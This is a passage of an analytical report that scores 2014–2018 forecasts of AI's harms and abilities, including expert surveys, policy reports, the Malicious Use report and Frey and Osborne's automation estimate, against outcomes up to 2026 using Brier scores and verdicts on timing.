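# What forecasters of 2014–2018 expected of AI's first harms, and what happened

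## The forecasts of 2014–2018 and how to score them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people usually think of as needing intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or playing chess. Progress sped up in the first half of the 2010s, mostly through machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The best systems went from labelling roughly 70% of its pictures correctly to 98% in about five years, compared with about 95% for people.

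Progress of this kind prompted a series of predictions about what AI would do to people, and how soon. Between 2014 and 2018, survey respondents, government advisers, academic panels and well-known individuals warned of mass unemployment, killer robots, faked videos, automated hacking, manipulation through social media, biased decisions and accidents. They mostly had narrow systems in mind. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found no "general purpose" AI and predicted that each new application would take years of specialised research. Most of the dates that forecasters gave have now passed, so we can check their predictions.

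### The documents

Surveys supplied most of the dates. For Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 1,896 experts answered a question about whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025, and split almost evenly. Pew calls this a canvassing, because the experts came by invitation and chose whether to reply. The percentages therefore describe the people who answered and nobody else. For the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), a council of the Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would arrive, and received 816 responses. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would match people at various tasks, and published the answers the next year as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

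The best-known open letter of the period was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each one. AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories.

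Four policy reports came out in the last months of 2016. *Life in 2030* was the first report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that plans to assess the field about every five years for a century. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker wrote the *AI Now* report after a symposium in New York that summer. The Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* in December.

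| Author | Date | Type | Horizon | Harms named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | August 2014 | Survey of invited experts | 2025 | Job loss, income inequality, breakdown of social order |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2015 | Open letter | "Years, not decades" for feasibility; none for the harms | Arms race, black-market sales, terrorism, assassination, repression, ethnic killing |
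| World Economic Forum | September 2015 | Survey of executives and experts | 2025 for the tipping points; none for the harms | Job losses, surveillance, hacking, echo chambers, unaccountable algorithms |
| AI100 | September 2016 | Report of an expert panel | 2030 | Biased policing, surveillance, displaced workers, less contact between people |
| Crawford and Whittaker (*AI Now*) | September 2016 | Symposium report | "Near term" | Biased decisions, widening inequality, harm to workers |
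| National Science and Technology Council | October 2016 | Government report | Mostly none | Wage inequality, unfair decisions, unsafe machines, cyberattacks, loss of human control over weapons |
| White House | December 2016 | Government report | "Years and decades" | Job loss, uneven across places, sectors and levels of education |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016, published 2017 | Survey of machine-learning researchers | Respondents gave their own dates or probabilities | Mostly dates for abilities; one question on whether human-level AI would turn out well or badly |
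| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | Workshop report | Five years | Automated hacking and phishing, drone attacks, faked videos, targeted propaganda, surveillance |

Gaps in the right-hand column usually reflect what the source set out to cover. Pew asked about jobs, so its respondents had no reason to mention hacking. The committee in charge of AI100 chose to study a typical North American city, so it left out military uses, but said it did not mean to play down their importance. Failing to mention a harm does not count as forecasting that it would not happen.

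### What the Stanford, AI Now and White House reports contained

Seventeen experts, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, wrote the AI100 report. It covered eight areas of city life: transport, home robots, health care, education, poor communities, policing, work and entertainment. The experts were optimistic. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and worried that public fear would slow the technology down or drive it underground.

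The panel said that software that predicts crime might lead police to target innocent people, that better video analysis could spread surveillance, and that media companies might come to control what each individual sees online. It expected AI to replace tasks before whole occupations and called the loss of all human jobs within one generation "highly unlikely", though it thought that in the long run a majority of citizens might find their labour worth too little to live on. The panel generally stated benefits more firmly than harms. It wrote that autonomous transport "will soon be commonplace" and that by 2030 cities "will rely heavily" on AI for public safety. It mostly used "may" and "could" for harms, and often mentioned an offsetting benefit. For example, it thought that careful use of AI might reduce discrimination overall, since a program is easier to audit than a person. Scoring only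 the firm statements would therefore mainly test the panel's forecasts of benefits.

The committee hoped that the report would prove useful "for both its failures and successes" at prediction, which is an open invitation to score it. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Society*, described the aim a little differently. Barbara Grosz had chaired the committee and Stone the panel, and they wanted the report to prompt conversation about how society might shape the technology. A report written for that purpose will include possibilities that its writers would not bet on.

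Crawford and Whittaker's *AI Now* covers four themes: health care, labour, inequality and ethics. It deals with systems that companies and public agencies were already using, and with who would be harmed by their mistakes. Much of the paper therefore describes 2016, and a scorer has to treat those parts differently from predictions about 2020.

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published the broadest report of all. It covered fairness in automated decisions, the safety of machines on unpredictable streets outside the laboratory, offensive and defensive hacking, and weapons. Its only clearly dated forecast was about what AI would be able to do. The covering letter, from two senior science officials, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence equal to a human's within 20 years, that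 is, by 2036. On jobs, the Council cited an analysis by the president's economic advisers, who thought that automation would hit lower-wage work hardest. That forecast has no date, but one can check whether those jobs suffered most.

The White House's December report dealt only with the economy. It advised policymakers to prepare for higher productivity, shifting demand for skills, uneven effects, churn in the job market, and some job loss that might or might not last. It also allowed that AI might have no large new effect on the economy, or might deliver a large shock. That range covers nearly every outcome, and the report acknowledged that the available evidence did not permit specific predictions. Its most specific forecast was that drivers and cashiers, at a minimum, were likely to see their jobs disappear or change.

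### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* bears on more of the harms than any of the other documents. It began with a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and 25 co-authors, from universities, think tanks, a digital-rights group and the AI company OpenAI, published it a year later after further research. Not every workshop participant endorsed every finding.

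The authors argued from general properties of AI systems. Once trained, a system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and anyone with more computers can run more copies. It may also do the task better than any human. It lets an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. Software and research papers spread quickly. AI systems also have their own weaknesses, which attackers can exploit. The authors predicted three changes from these properties: existing threats would grow, new ones would appear, and the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

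Much of the argument depends on a trade-off that attackers normally face between quality and quantity. A fraudulent email tailored to its victim works better than a generic one, but tailoring takes skilled labour, so only valuable targets are worth the effort. If software does the research and writing, this trade-off weakens, and less valuable targets become worth attacking too. The paper applies this kind of reasoning to three domains: digital security, which covers attacks on computer systems and their users; physical security, which covers drones, vehicles and other machines; and political security, which covers surveillance, propaganda and faked evidence.

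*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered only harm that somebody intends, and only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was "plausible in the next 5 years". The requirement of intent excluded mass unemployment, accidents, a race between developers who cut corners on safety, and wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast for anyone to stop them. The paper called these threats real and urgent, but left them to others.

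The paper says its scenarios are not "definitive forecasts", because some might not be technically possible within five years and others might be possible without anyone carrying them out. The five years therefore apply to what attackers would be able to do. Elsewhere the paper makes firmer predictions, using "we expect" about the general direction of attacks, though usually on the condition that nobody builds adequate defences.

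The horizon, meaning the period within which a forecast or warning places an event, was also longer in the report's publicity than in the report itself. In the University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh referred to "the next five to ten years", and the university's own summary gave the next decade. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019) returned to five years. The difference can change how a forecast is scored. An attack that first became possible in 2025 would miss the report's horizon, which ended in February 2023, but fall within the one in the press release.

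### Forecasts, warnings and the stages of a harm

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, with a date, a period or a probability attached. A warning is a statement that a harm is possible, or likely unless somebody acts, and it often has no date. The weapons letter contains both. Its signatories forecast that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades". They also warned that it would "only be a matter of time" before such weapons reached the black market and terrorists, but gave no date after which that claim could be judged false.

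A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. The signatories wanted a ban. If governments had agreed on one in 2017 and no such weapon had ever appeared, the warning would look mistaken because it had worked. The absence of a harm therefore does not count against a warning as it does against a forecast.

To be scored, a forecast needs a resolution criterion as well as a date. The criterion is the observable fact that decides whether the forecast came true. The World Economic Forum gave a clear one, since anyone with vehicle registrations can check whether driverless cars make up 10% of the cars on US roads. Pew Research Center gave a date but named no statistic that would settle whether AI had displaced more jobs than it created, so two honest scorers could look at the same labour market and disagree. One Pew respondent, the *New York Times* writer John Markoff, complained that the form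 had no box for his answer, "too hard to predict".

It also matters which stage of a harm the forecaster had in mind. Technical feasibility is the point at which somebody has shown that an AI system can do the thing in question. The first documented harm is the earliest well-sourced case in which that use or failure of AI hurt someone. Harm at scale shows up in official counts or representative data. For example, Brundage and colleagues noted that technology for imitating voices was already on its way to market in 2017. That establishes feasibility, but not when a criminal first fooled a victim with a cloned voice, or when such frauds became common enough for the police to count them. Years can pass between these stages, so a forecaster may be right about one and badly wrong about the next.

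### The Brier score

Where a forecaster gave a probability, there is a standard way to mark it. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong, so lower is better.

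Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which is good. If it does happen, the forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A 50% forecast scores 0.5² = 0.25 either way, so someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. That makes 0.25 a useful benchmark for forecasts that provide no information.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. Saying 0% gives an expected score of 0.20, and saying 50% gives 0.25. A single result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given a 20% chance will still happen one time in five.

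Few of the documents can be scored this way, because most contain no probabilities. The surveys often report the share of respondents who expected something, which is different from the probability they gave it. If 48% of experts answered yes, they might all have been certain of their answers, with none putting the chance at 48%. One can still use the share in the formula as though it were the group's probability, but the score then applies to the pooled answers rather than to any individual forecaster.

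### Two verdicts for each forecast

Since the Brier score fits so little of the material, most of the scoring has to use words. Each forecast gets a verdict on timing and a verdict on form. The verdict on timing takes one of five values:

- **Already present:** the harm was on record before the document came out.
- **On time:** it arrived within the stated horizon.
- **Late:** it arrived after the horizon had ended.
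- **Not yet:** it had not arrived by December 2026. If the horizon is still open, as with Stanford's 2030, this is no mark against the forecaster.
- **Cannot be scored:** the statement has no horizon, or nothing observable would settle it.

The verdict on form is whether the victims, perpetrators and mechanism were those the forecaster described. It is separate because a forecaster can be right about the date and wrong about nearly everything else. For example, suppose someone forecast in 2015 that burglars would use AI to open electronic locks by 2020, and in 2019 landlords started using it to lock out their tenants. The forecaster would have been right about when AI and locks would lead to harm, but a city that had prepared for burglars would have prepared for the wrong problem.

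"Years, not decades" is read here as within ten years, so the weapons letter's forecast ran out in July 2025. A generous reading could allow nineteen years, since "decades" is plural, but most people who read the letter in 2015 would have thought of something nearer, and the shorter limit gives the claim a fair chance of being proved wrong. Each dated forecast is also scored on the stage it dates. The signatories put a date on feasibility, so the verdict depends on whether the weapons were feasible by then. Undated warnings get a verdict on form only. For the Malicious Use report, the horizon is the five years stated in the document, and where the looser "five to ten" would change the outcome, the verdict gives both results.

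### Why the scores need care

These documents are the ones that journalists quoted and later writers cited, so they are not a random sample of the period's forecasts. A prediction can become famous because it was frightening, because its author was well known, or because it came true, and nobody has a list of the forgotten ones. A tally of hits and misses among the famous forecasts is therefore a poor measure of how well people in 2016 could predict in general.

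The documents are also not independent of one another. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was vice-chair of the council that ran the World Economic Forum survey and sat on the AI100 panel a few months later. The same panel cited Crawford on bias in data. Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans helped write both the survey of machine-learning researchers and the Malicious Use report. When several of these documents name the same harm, the agreement may reflect the views of one group of acquaintances.

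Hindsight bias is harder to guard against. Anyone who scores these statements in 2026 knows what happened and tends to read vague wording to fit it. "Manipulate user behavior", for example, can describe almost any social-media scandal. Scorers can reduce this bias somewhat by defining each phrase before they look at the record, but they have usually seen the record already.

The hardest part of scoring these forecasts is establishing that AI caused a harm. The White House report warned that automation's effects on jobs would be hard to separate from those of globalisation, weaker competition, declining bargaining power and past policy. Brundage and colleagues saw a similar problem with crime. In early 2018 they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they added that a successful phishing campaign looks much the same whether a machine, a person or a simple script wrote the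 messages. An employer may blame AI for layoffs that were coming anyway, and a fraud victim may never learn that the voice on the telephone was synthetic. Where well-informed people still disagree about the cause, a verdict of "on time" holds only for those who accept that AI was responsible.

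## Two surveys that put dates on their expectations

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is better suited to Brier scoring than any other document of the period. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but the two groups came from much the same parts of the world.

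Part of the survey covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. These are abilities, not harms, so this report judges the timing of the forecasts but not their form. Some of the abilities could still be used to cause harm. A telephone fraudster, for instance, could use software that reads aloud as convincingly as an actor. The answers therefore show how well people in the field could foresee what the technology would soon make possible.

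### The tasks and the two ways of asking

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the tasks. Each researcher saw four of them, picked at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each one. Most of the descriptions are precise. For example, the laundry task requires a robot to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and the Go task requires a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than those players have played.

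A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to, and respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would want to. This makes it hard to show that a forecast was wrong. Researchers gave AI even odds of beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds within four years. No AI had done so by 2023, but perhaps no large laboratory had seriously tried.

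Grace and colleagues asked about each task in two ways. They asked some respondents how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, and others how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Somebody with settled views would give matching answers to both, but the answers of the researchers surveyed depended on which question they got. Those asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a song good enough for the US Top 40 gave a median answer of ten years, but those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

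The two ways of asking gave different forecasts for many of the tasks. In the medians AI Impacts published, researchers who named years gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least even odds within a decade, while those who named probabilities did so for only 16. To get a single forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which put 20 tasks within ten years. They weighted both ways of asking equally because they had no evidence about which gives better forecasts.

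Wording mattered even more for the question of when machines could do all human work. Researchers expected machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people in 45 years, but to be able to take over every *occupation* in 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Many respondents had probably never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot.

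### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities produced the best-known scoring of the survey's tasks (Levermore 2023). In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, he checked which tasks an AI system had publicly done. The survey counted a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could do it with a year's work, so he treated anything done by then as feasible a year earlier. He then compared the results with what researchers had expected to be feasible five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

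To work out how many the researchers had expected, he estimated a probability for each task by eye and added them up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9.4

So they expected about 9, and got 10.

For the Brier score, he used a cruder method. Each task's curve had only three points, and five and a half years usually fell between two of them, so he used the lower probability. For example, researchers had given AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he scored their forecast as 10%. He also raised any probability below 10% to 10%. That left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%.

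A task at 10% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total if it did not happen and 0.9² = 0.81 if it did. A task at 50% adds 0.25 either way. The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. Six successes whose probabilities he had rounded down to 10% account for more than two-thirds of the total.

A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the benchmark of 0.25, so Levermore compared it with the scores of altered versions of the same forecasts. Making every date 1.5 times later gave 0.27, making every date 1.5 times sooner gave 0.29, and shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks gave 0.31. He concluded that the researchers had been about right on the overall pace and had some idea of which tasks would come first. The 0.31 comes from a single shuffle, so another could have given a rather different score.

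Levermore's rounding makes little difference to the main score, although he thought it penalised the researchers unfairly. Drawing straight lines between the points and reading off the probability at five and a half years gives a score of 0.22. The Python forecast scores better this way because its probability rises to 24%, but the Angry Birds forecast scores worse because its probability rises to 80% and the task had not happened. The rounding matters more when the researchers' dates are compared with later and sooner ones. On the straight-line method, the later dates score 0.23 and the sooner ones 0.25, so the researchers' own dates still score best, but by a small margin. With 32 tasks, that is weak evidence that they had the pace right.

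The score also depends on close calls. The writer Scott Alexander graded the same tasks in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and agreed with Levermore on all but one, which was to write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Alexander counted the task as met by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, but Levermore did not. Changing that verdict raises Levermore's score from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the benchmark.

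Alexander was impressed by the 2016 answers until he looked at the survey Grace repeated in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. AI could do nine of the tasks sooner than the new group expected, and none later. It could already do some of them before the survey. For example, an AI system had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT could do five more tasks about three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

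He suspects that people say "five to ten years" about any problem that sounds hard but not impossible, whatever the year. The answers fit this fairly well. In the six years between the surveys, the median task's expected date moved back by three years. If he is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky, because they gave their usual answer shortly before a burst of progress that happened to match it.

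### The tasks ten years on

The ten-year mark passed in June 2026. Respondents who named years gave 15 of the 32 tasks even odds at exactly ten years. The table covers nine of these and adds laundry, which had even odds at five and a half years. The verdicts are this report's own and follow Levermore's rule that a task was feasible a year before somebody did it, so each "not met" could still change until June 2027. The percentages are the median answers of researchers who were asked for a probability at ten years.

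| Task | Chance given for 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 65% | Met, 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 57.5% | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 55% | Not met |
| Write Python code for a simple sorting method | 50% | Met, 2021 |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a video from another angle | 50% | Met, 2021 |
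| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | Met, 2020 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Met, 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 40% | Met, 2022 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 30% | Met, 2026 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | Undecided |

The dates up to 2022, except the one for Atari, are Alexander's, and Levermore also counted those five tasks as met. One of the five, the Python task, gives the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, could produce sorting programs in 2021, but it had trained on public code that included them. Codex therefore meets the condition only if it applies to what the user supplies and not to the training data. Another, the video task, appears in Levermore's table as making a video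 from a photograph, but the original asks for a three-dimensional model of a scene built from a short video, good enough to show the scene from a substantially different angle.

Both men marked the Atari task as not met, although DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari test in 2020. Hundreds of other Atari games exist, so a strict reader could still call the task unmet. But the researchers probably had the standard test in mind, and a lab that could master those 57 games could most likely have handled the rest with another year's work.

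Robots' running times fell quickly. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the phone company Honor ran the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is about 57 minutes, and the winner of the robots' race a year earlier took 2 hours and 40 minutes. The Honor robot steered itself, and its average pace works out to about 12 minutes for 5 km, while the fastest men need more than twelve and a half. It fell near the end and needed help to get up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). That might have cost it a race against a champion. But in August another humanoid ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes and 21.64 seconds, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*, which is over a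 minute faster than any person has run it. These results are enough to show that a laboratory could win the 5 km race, even if nobody stages it.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, ranked folding laundry among the household tasks closest to real use for robots, though they found that robots typically work three to ten times slower than people. At a trade fair in January 2026, a heise reporter watched a robot fold shirts neatly without help, but it sometimes needed five attempts to grab a corner (*Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself*, 2026). *WARP-RM* (2026), which presents a method for choosing training data, allowed its robot four minutes to take a crumpled T-shirt from a bin, fold it and put it aside.

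The best figures came in the autumn. The company XYZ cut its robot's time per garment from about 50 seconds to about 25, with 96% success, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). In *FoldBack*, Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on 33 real garments of six kinds. It folded 75.2% of them successfully, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. A store employee has to fold quickly and handle whatever garments are in the pile. No robot has publicly matched a store employee on both, but one may well do so before June 2027.

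Robots are much further from building LEGO sets. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) describes a November 2026 test in which two robot arms had to pull apart structures totalling six to nine bricks and sort the pieces into trays. Building a set is the reverse task, and many sets contain hundreds of pieces. Rivière and Denain looked at a similar problem, assembling flat-pack furniture, and found that robots had done only parts of the job.

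The song is harder to judge. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. A song needs far fewer buyers to lead that chart than to enter the Top 40. But the task only requires a song to be "good enough", and many good songs never chart because nobody promotes them.

Leaving out the song, seven of the nine tasks were achieved, while the percentages in the table add up to an expected total of between four and five. The Brier score for the nine is 0.29, worse than giving every task 50%, and it stays between 0.27 and 0.31 whether the song is counted as a success or a failure. The count probably exaggerates how far the researchers underestimated progress, because these are tasks with good public evidence, not a random sample, and successes leave more evidence than failures. The order of the tasks is more informative,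 because the two that failed, LEGO and laundry, had the second- and third-highest odds of the nine.

### Two mathematical tasks that came decades early

The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, within 35 years, or by 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. DeepSeek's result came about 25 years earlier than forecast, and also before 2027, the revised date researchers gave in the 2022 survey.

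The respondents expected an even longer wait of 50 years for AI that could routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals and also choose which theorems to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. People still chose the problems. They gave the model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). AI could therefore prove such theorems about four decades earlier than forecast, but it is less clear whether it can choose them.

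Researchers who were asked for a probability gave both tasks a 5% chance within ten years. A 5% forecast of something that happens adds 0.95² ≈ 0.90 to the Brier total. Counting both as met and adding them to the nine raises the average from 0.29 to 0.40. The higher average isn't a fair score for the whole survey, because these two were chosen for having gone wrong, but it shows how much two confident mistakes can worsen the average of a number of reasonable guesses.

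### The World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum had surveyed its executives and technology experts a year earlier, in March 2015. Respondents dated each tipping point by choosing a range, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". The Forum reported the average year in which respondents expected each tipping point and the share who expected it within ten years.

The average leaves out everyone who answered "never". This hardly matters for most items, but 30.5% of respondents gave that answer about an AI machine joining a corporate board of directors. The published date for that event is 2026, although only 45% of respondents expected it by 2025. The Forum considered counting each "never" as an arbitrary number of years, such as 50, but decided that this was less sound. Using 50 years would have moved the date to about 2038. A median would have avoided the problem,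 because "never" can rank after every other answer without being turned into a number.

Three of the items concerned AI or robots at work, not counting driverless cars, which belong with the truck-driving forecasts. All three are too vague for anyone to tell whether they came true.

In the Forum's survey, 87% of respondents expected a robotic pharmacist in the United States by 2025, but the Forum did not define the term. The University of California, San Francisco, had opened a hospital pharmacy in 2011 where robots picked and packaged the pills. If that counts, the event had already happened four years before the survey. If a pharmacist must hold a licence, check prescriptions and advise patients, it has not happened yet.

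**AI performing 30% of corporate audits (75%).** Accounting firms use AI for parts of many audits, such as searching ledgers for odd entries and reading contracts. In the US, a registered accounting firm must still sign off a listed company's accounts. The share of audits "performed by AI" could be close to zero or well above 30%, depending on how much of the work AI must do for an audit to count. No official statistic tracks this share.

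**An AI machine on a corporate board (45%).** In 2014, before the survey, a Hong Kong investment firm called Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had given a board seat to a program called VITAL. This was largely a publicity exercise. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human beings, so on a strict reading the event would require a change in the law there, however capable the machine is.

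Some of the survey items that weren't about AI are easier to check, and they suggest that the respondents were too optimistic. About 79% expected 90% of the world's population to have regular internet access by 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated the actual figure at about three-quarters. And 76% expected the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver, which no surgeon had carried out by then. Treating those shares as probabilities gives each forecast a Brier score of about 0.6.

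### What the two groups got right

The researchers did better, but they had the easier job. They had to predict what a well-funded laboratory could do in a year if it tried. Most of the tipping points in the Forum's survey also required customers, regulators and professions to accept the technology. An AI may be able to do most of an audit long before anyone lets it, and a forecaster who knows only the technology is no better placed than others to predict how long that delay will last.

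The researchers also had much better questions, each with a paragraph of detail about the task. People can still argue over the Atari or Python tasks, but they are arguing about something definite. With the robotic pharmacist, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast came true by 2011 or has yet to come true.

The researchers came close on how many tasks AI would be able to do by 2023, but were less reliable about which ones. The second error is serious for anyone preparing for harms. A government that relied on the 2016 median forecasts would have expected robots to fold clothes and build LEGO sets at about the time that software learned to write essays and code. It would have had good reason to worry about shop and factory workers first, and about writers and programmers later.

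## Mass job loss

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, which is the best-known figure in the debate about AI and employment. The working paper, by an economist and a machine-learning researcher at Oxford University, was published in a journal in 2017 and had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019. Other researchers used its ratings to estimate potential job losses in Australia, Japan, Finland and dozens of developing countries. It came out just before the other forecasts, many of which were partly a response to it.

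### Where the 47% came from

Frey and Osborne began with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills each occupation requires, which gave them usable data on 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 that they felt sure about. They marked an occupation as automatable if the latest computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data to learn from. They marked 37 as automatable, including cashiers, accountants and fast-food cooks. The other 33 included surgeons, lawyers and hairdressers.

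To rate the remaining occupations they used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. They expected computers to struggle with three kinds of work, and chose nine O*NET measures of how much of it a job involves:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- **Creativity:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- **Social skill:** reading other people's reactions, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

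The classifier learned from the 70 examples how these measures went with the labels. It then gave each of the 702 occupations a score, f, which depended mostly on the labels of occupations with similar measures, and turned the score into a probability of automation:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives 95%, and a score of −3 gives 5%. The classifier's probabilities could also differ from the labels used to train it. The people who trained it had marked waiters as not automatable, but it gave waiters a 94% probability because their measures resembled those of jobs marked automatable. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, wrote that events had proved the classifier right, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019.

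To check the method, the authors trained the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and had it rate the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation the group had marked automatable and one it had not, the classifier rated the first higher about 89% of the time. It was therefore good at imitating the group's judgements, but the test could not show whether those judgements were right about the future.

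The paper classed occupations as high-risk if their probability of automation was 70% or more. These occupations employed 47% of US workers, while medium-risk occupations employed 19% and low-risk ones 33%.

The paper describes the high-risk jobs as automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It makes "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". That number would depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance, which the paper leaves out. In 2018, when people were reading the 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment, Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction", only an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were. They pointed out that over 40% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2% do now, so 47% was not an extraordinary figure.

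This is a fair description of the 47%, but the 2013 paper also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline". It described a first wave in which computers would probably replace most workers in transport and logistics, the bulk of office support staff, and factory workers. This prediction about which jobs would go first can be checked even without a date.

### The dispute over the method

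Other researchers started from the same 70 labels and got much lower figures. The economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that estimates should be based on individual workers' tasks, because people with the same job title do different work. Using a survey of adults' skills and tasks, they estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later took a similar approach and estimated 10% for the United States and an average of 14% across its members.

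Osborne and Frey objected that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, education and income to predict whether a machine could do their jobs. In that model, a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi was less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who had driven taxis for decades. They also doubted that differences between workers' tasks would protect many jobs, because employers can reorganise work to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did different tasks depending on their soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all of them ended up using tractors.

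They have a point about the size of the gap. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, severely criticize the 47% estimate, but they too doubt that differences between workers explain the Mannheim result. They think the result was low mainly because the survey grouped workers into only 39 broad occupations, which blurs the difference between safe and risky jobs.

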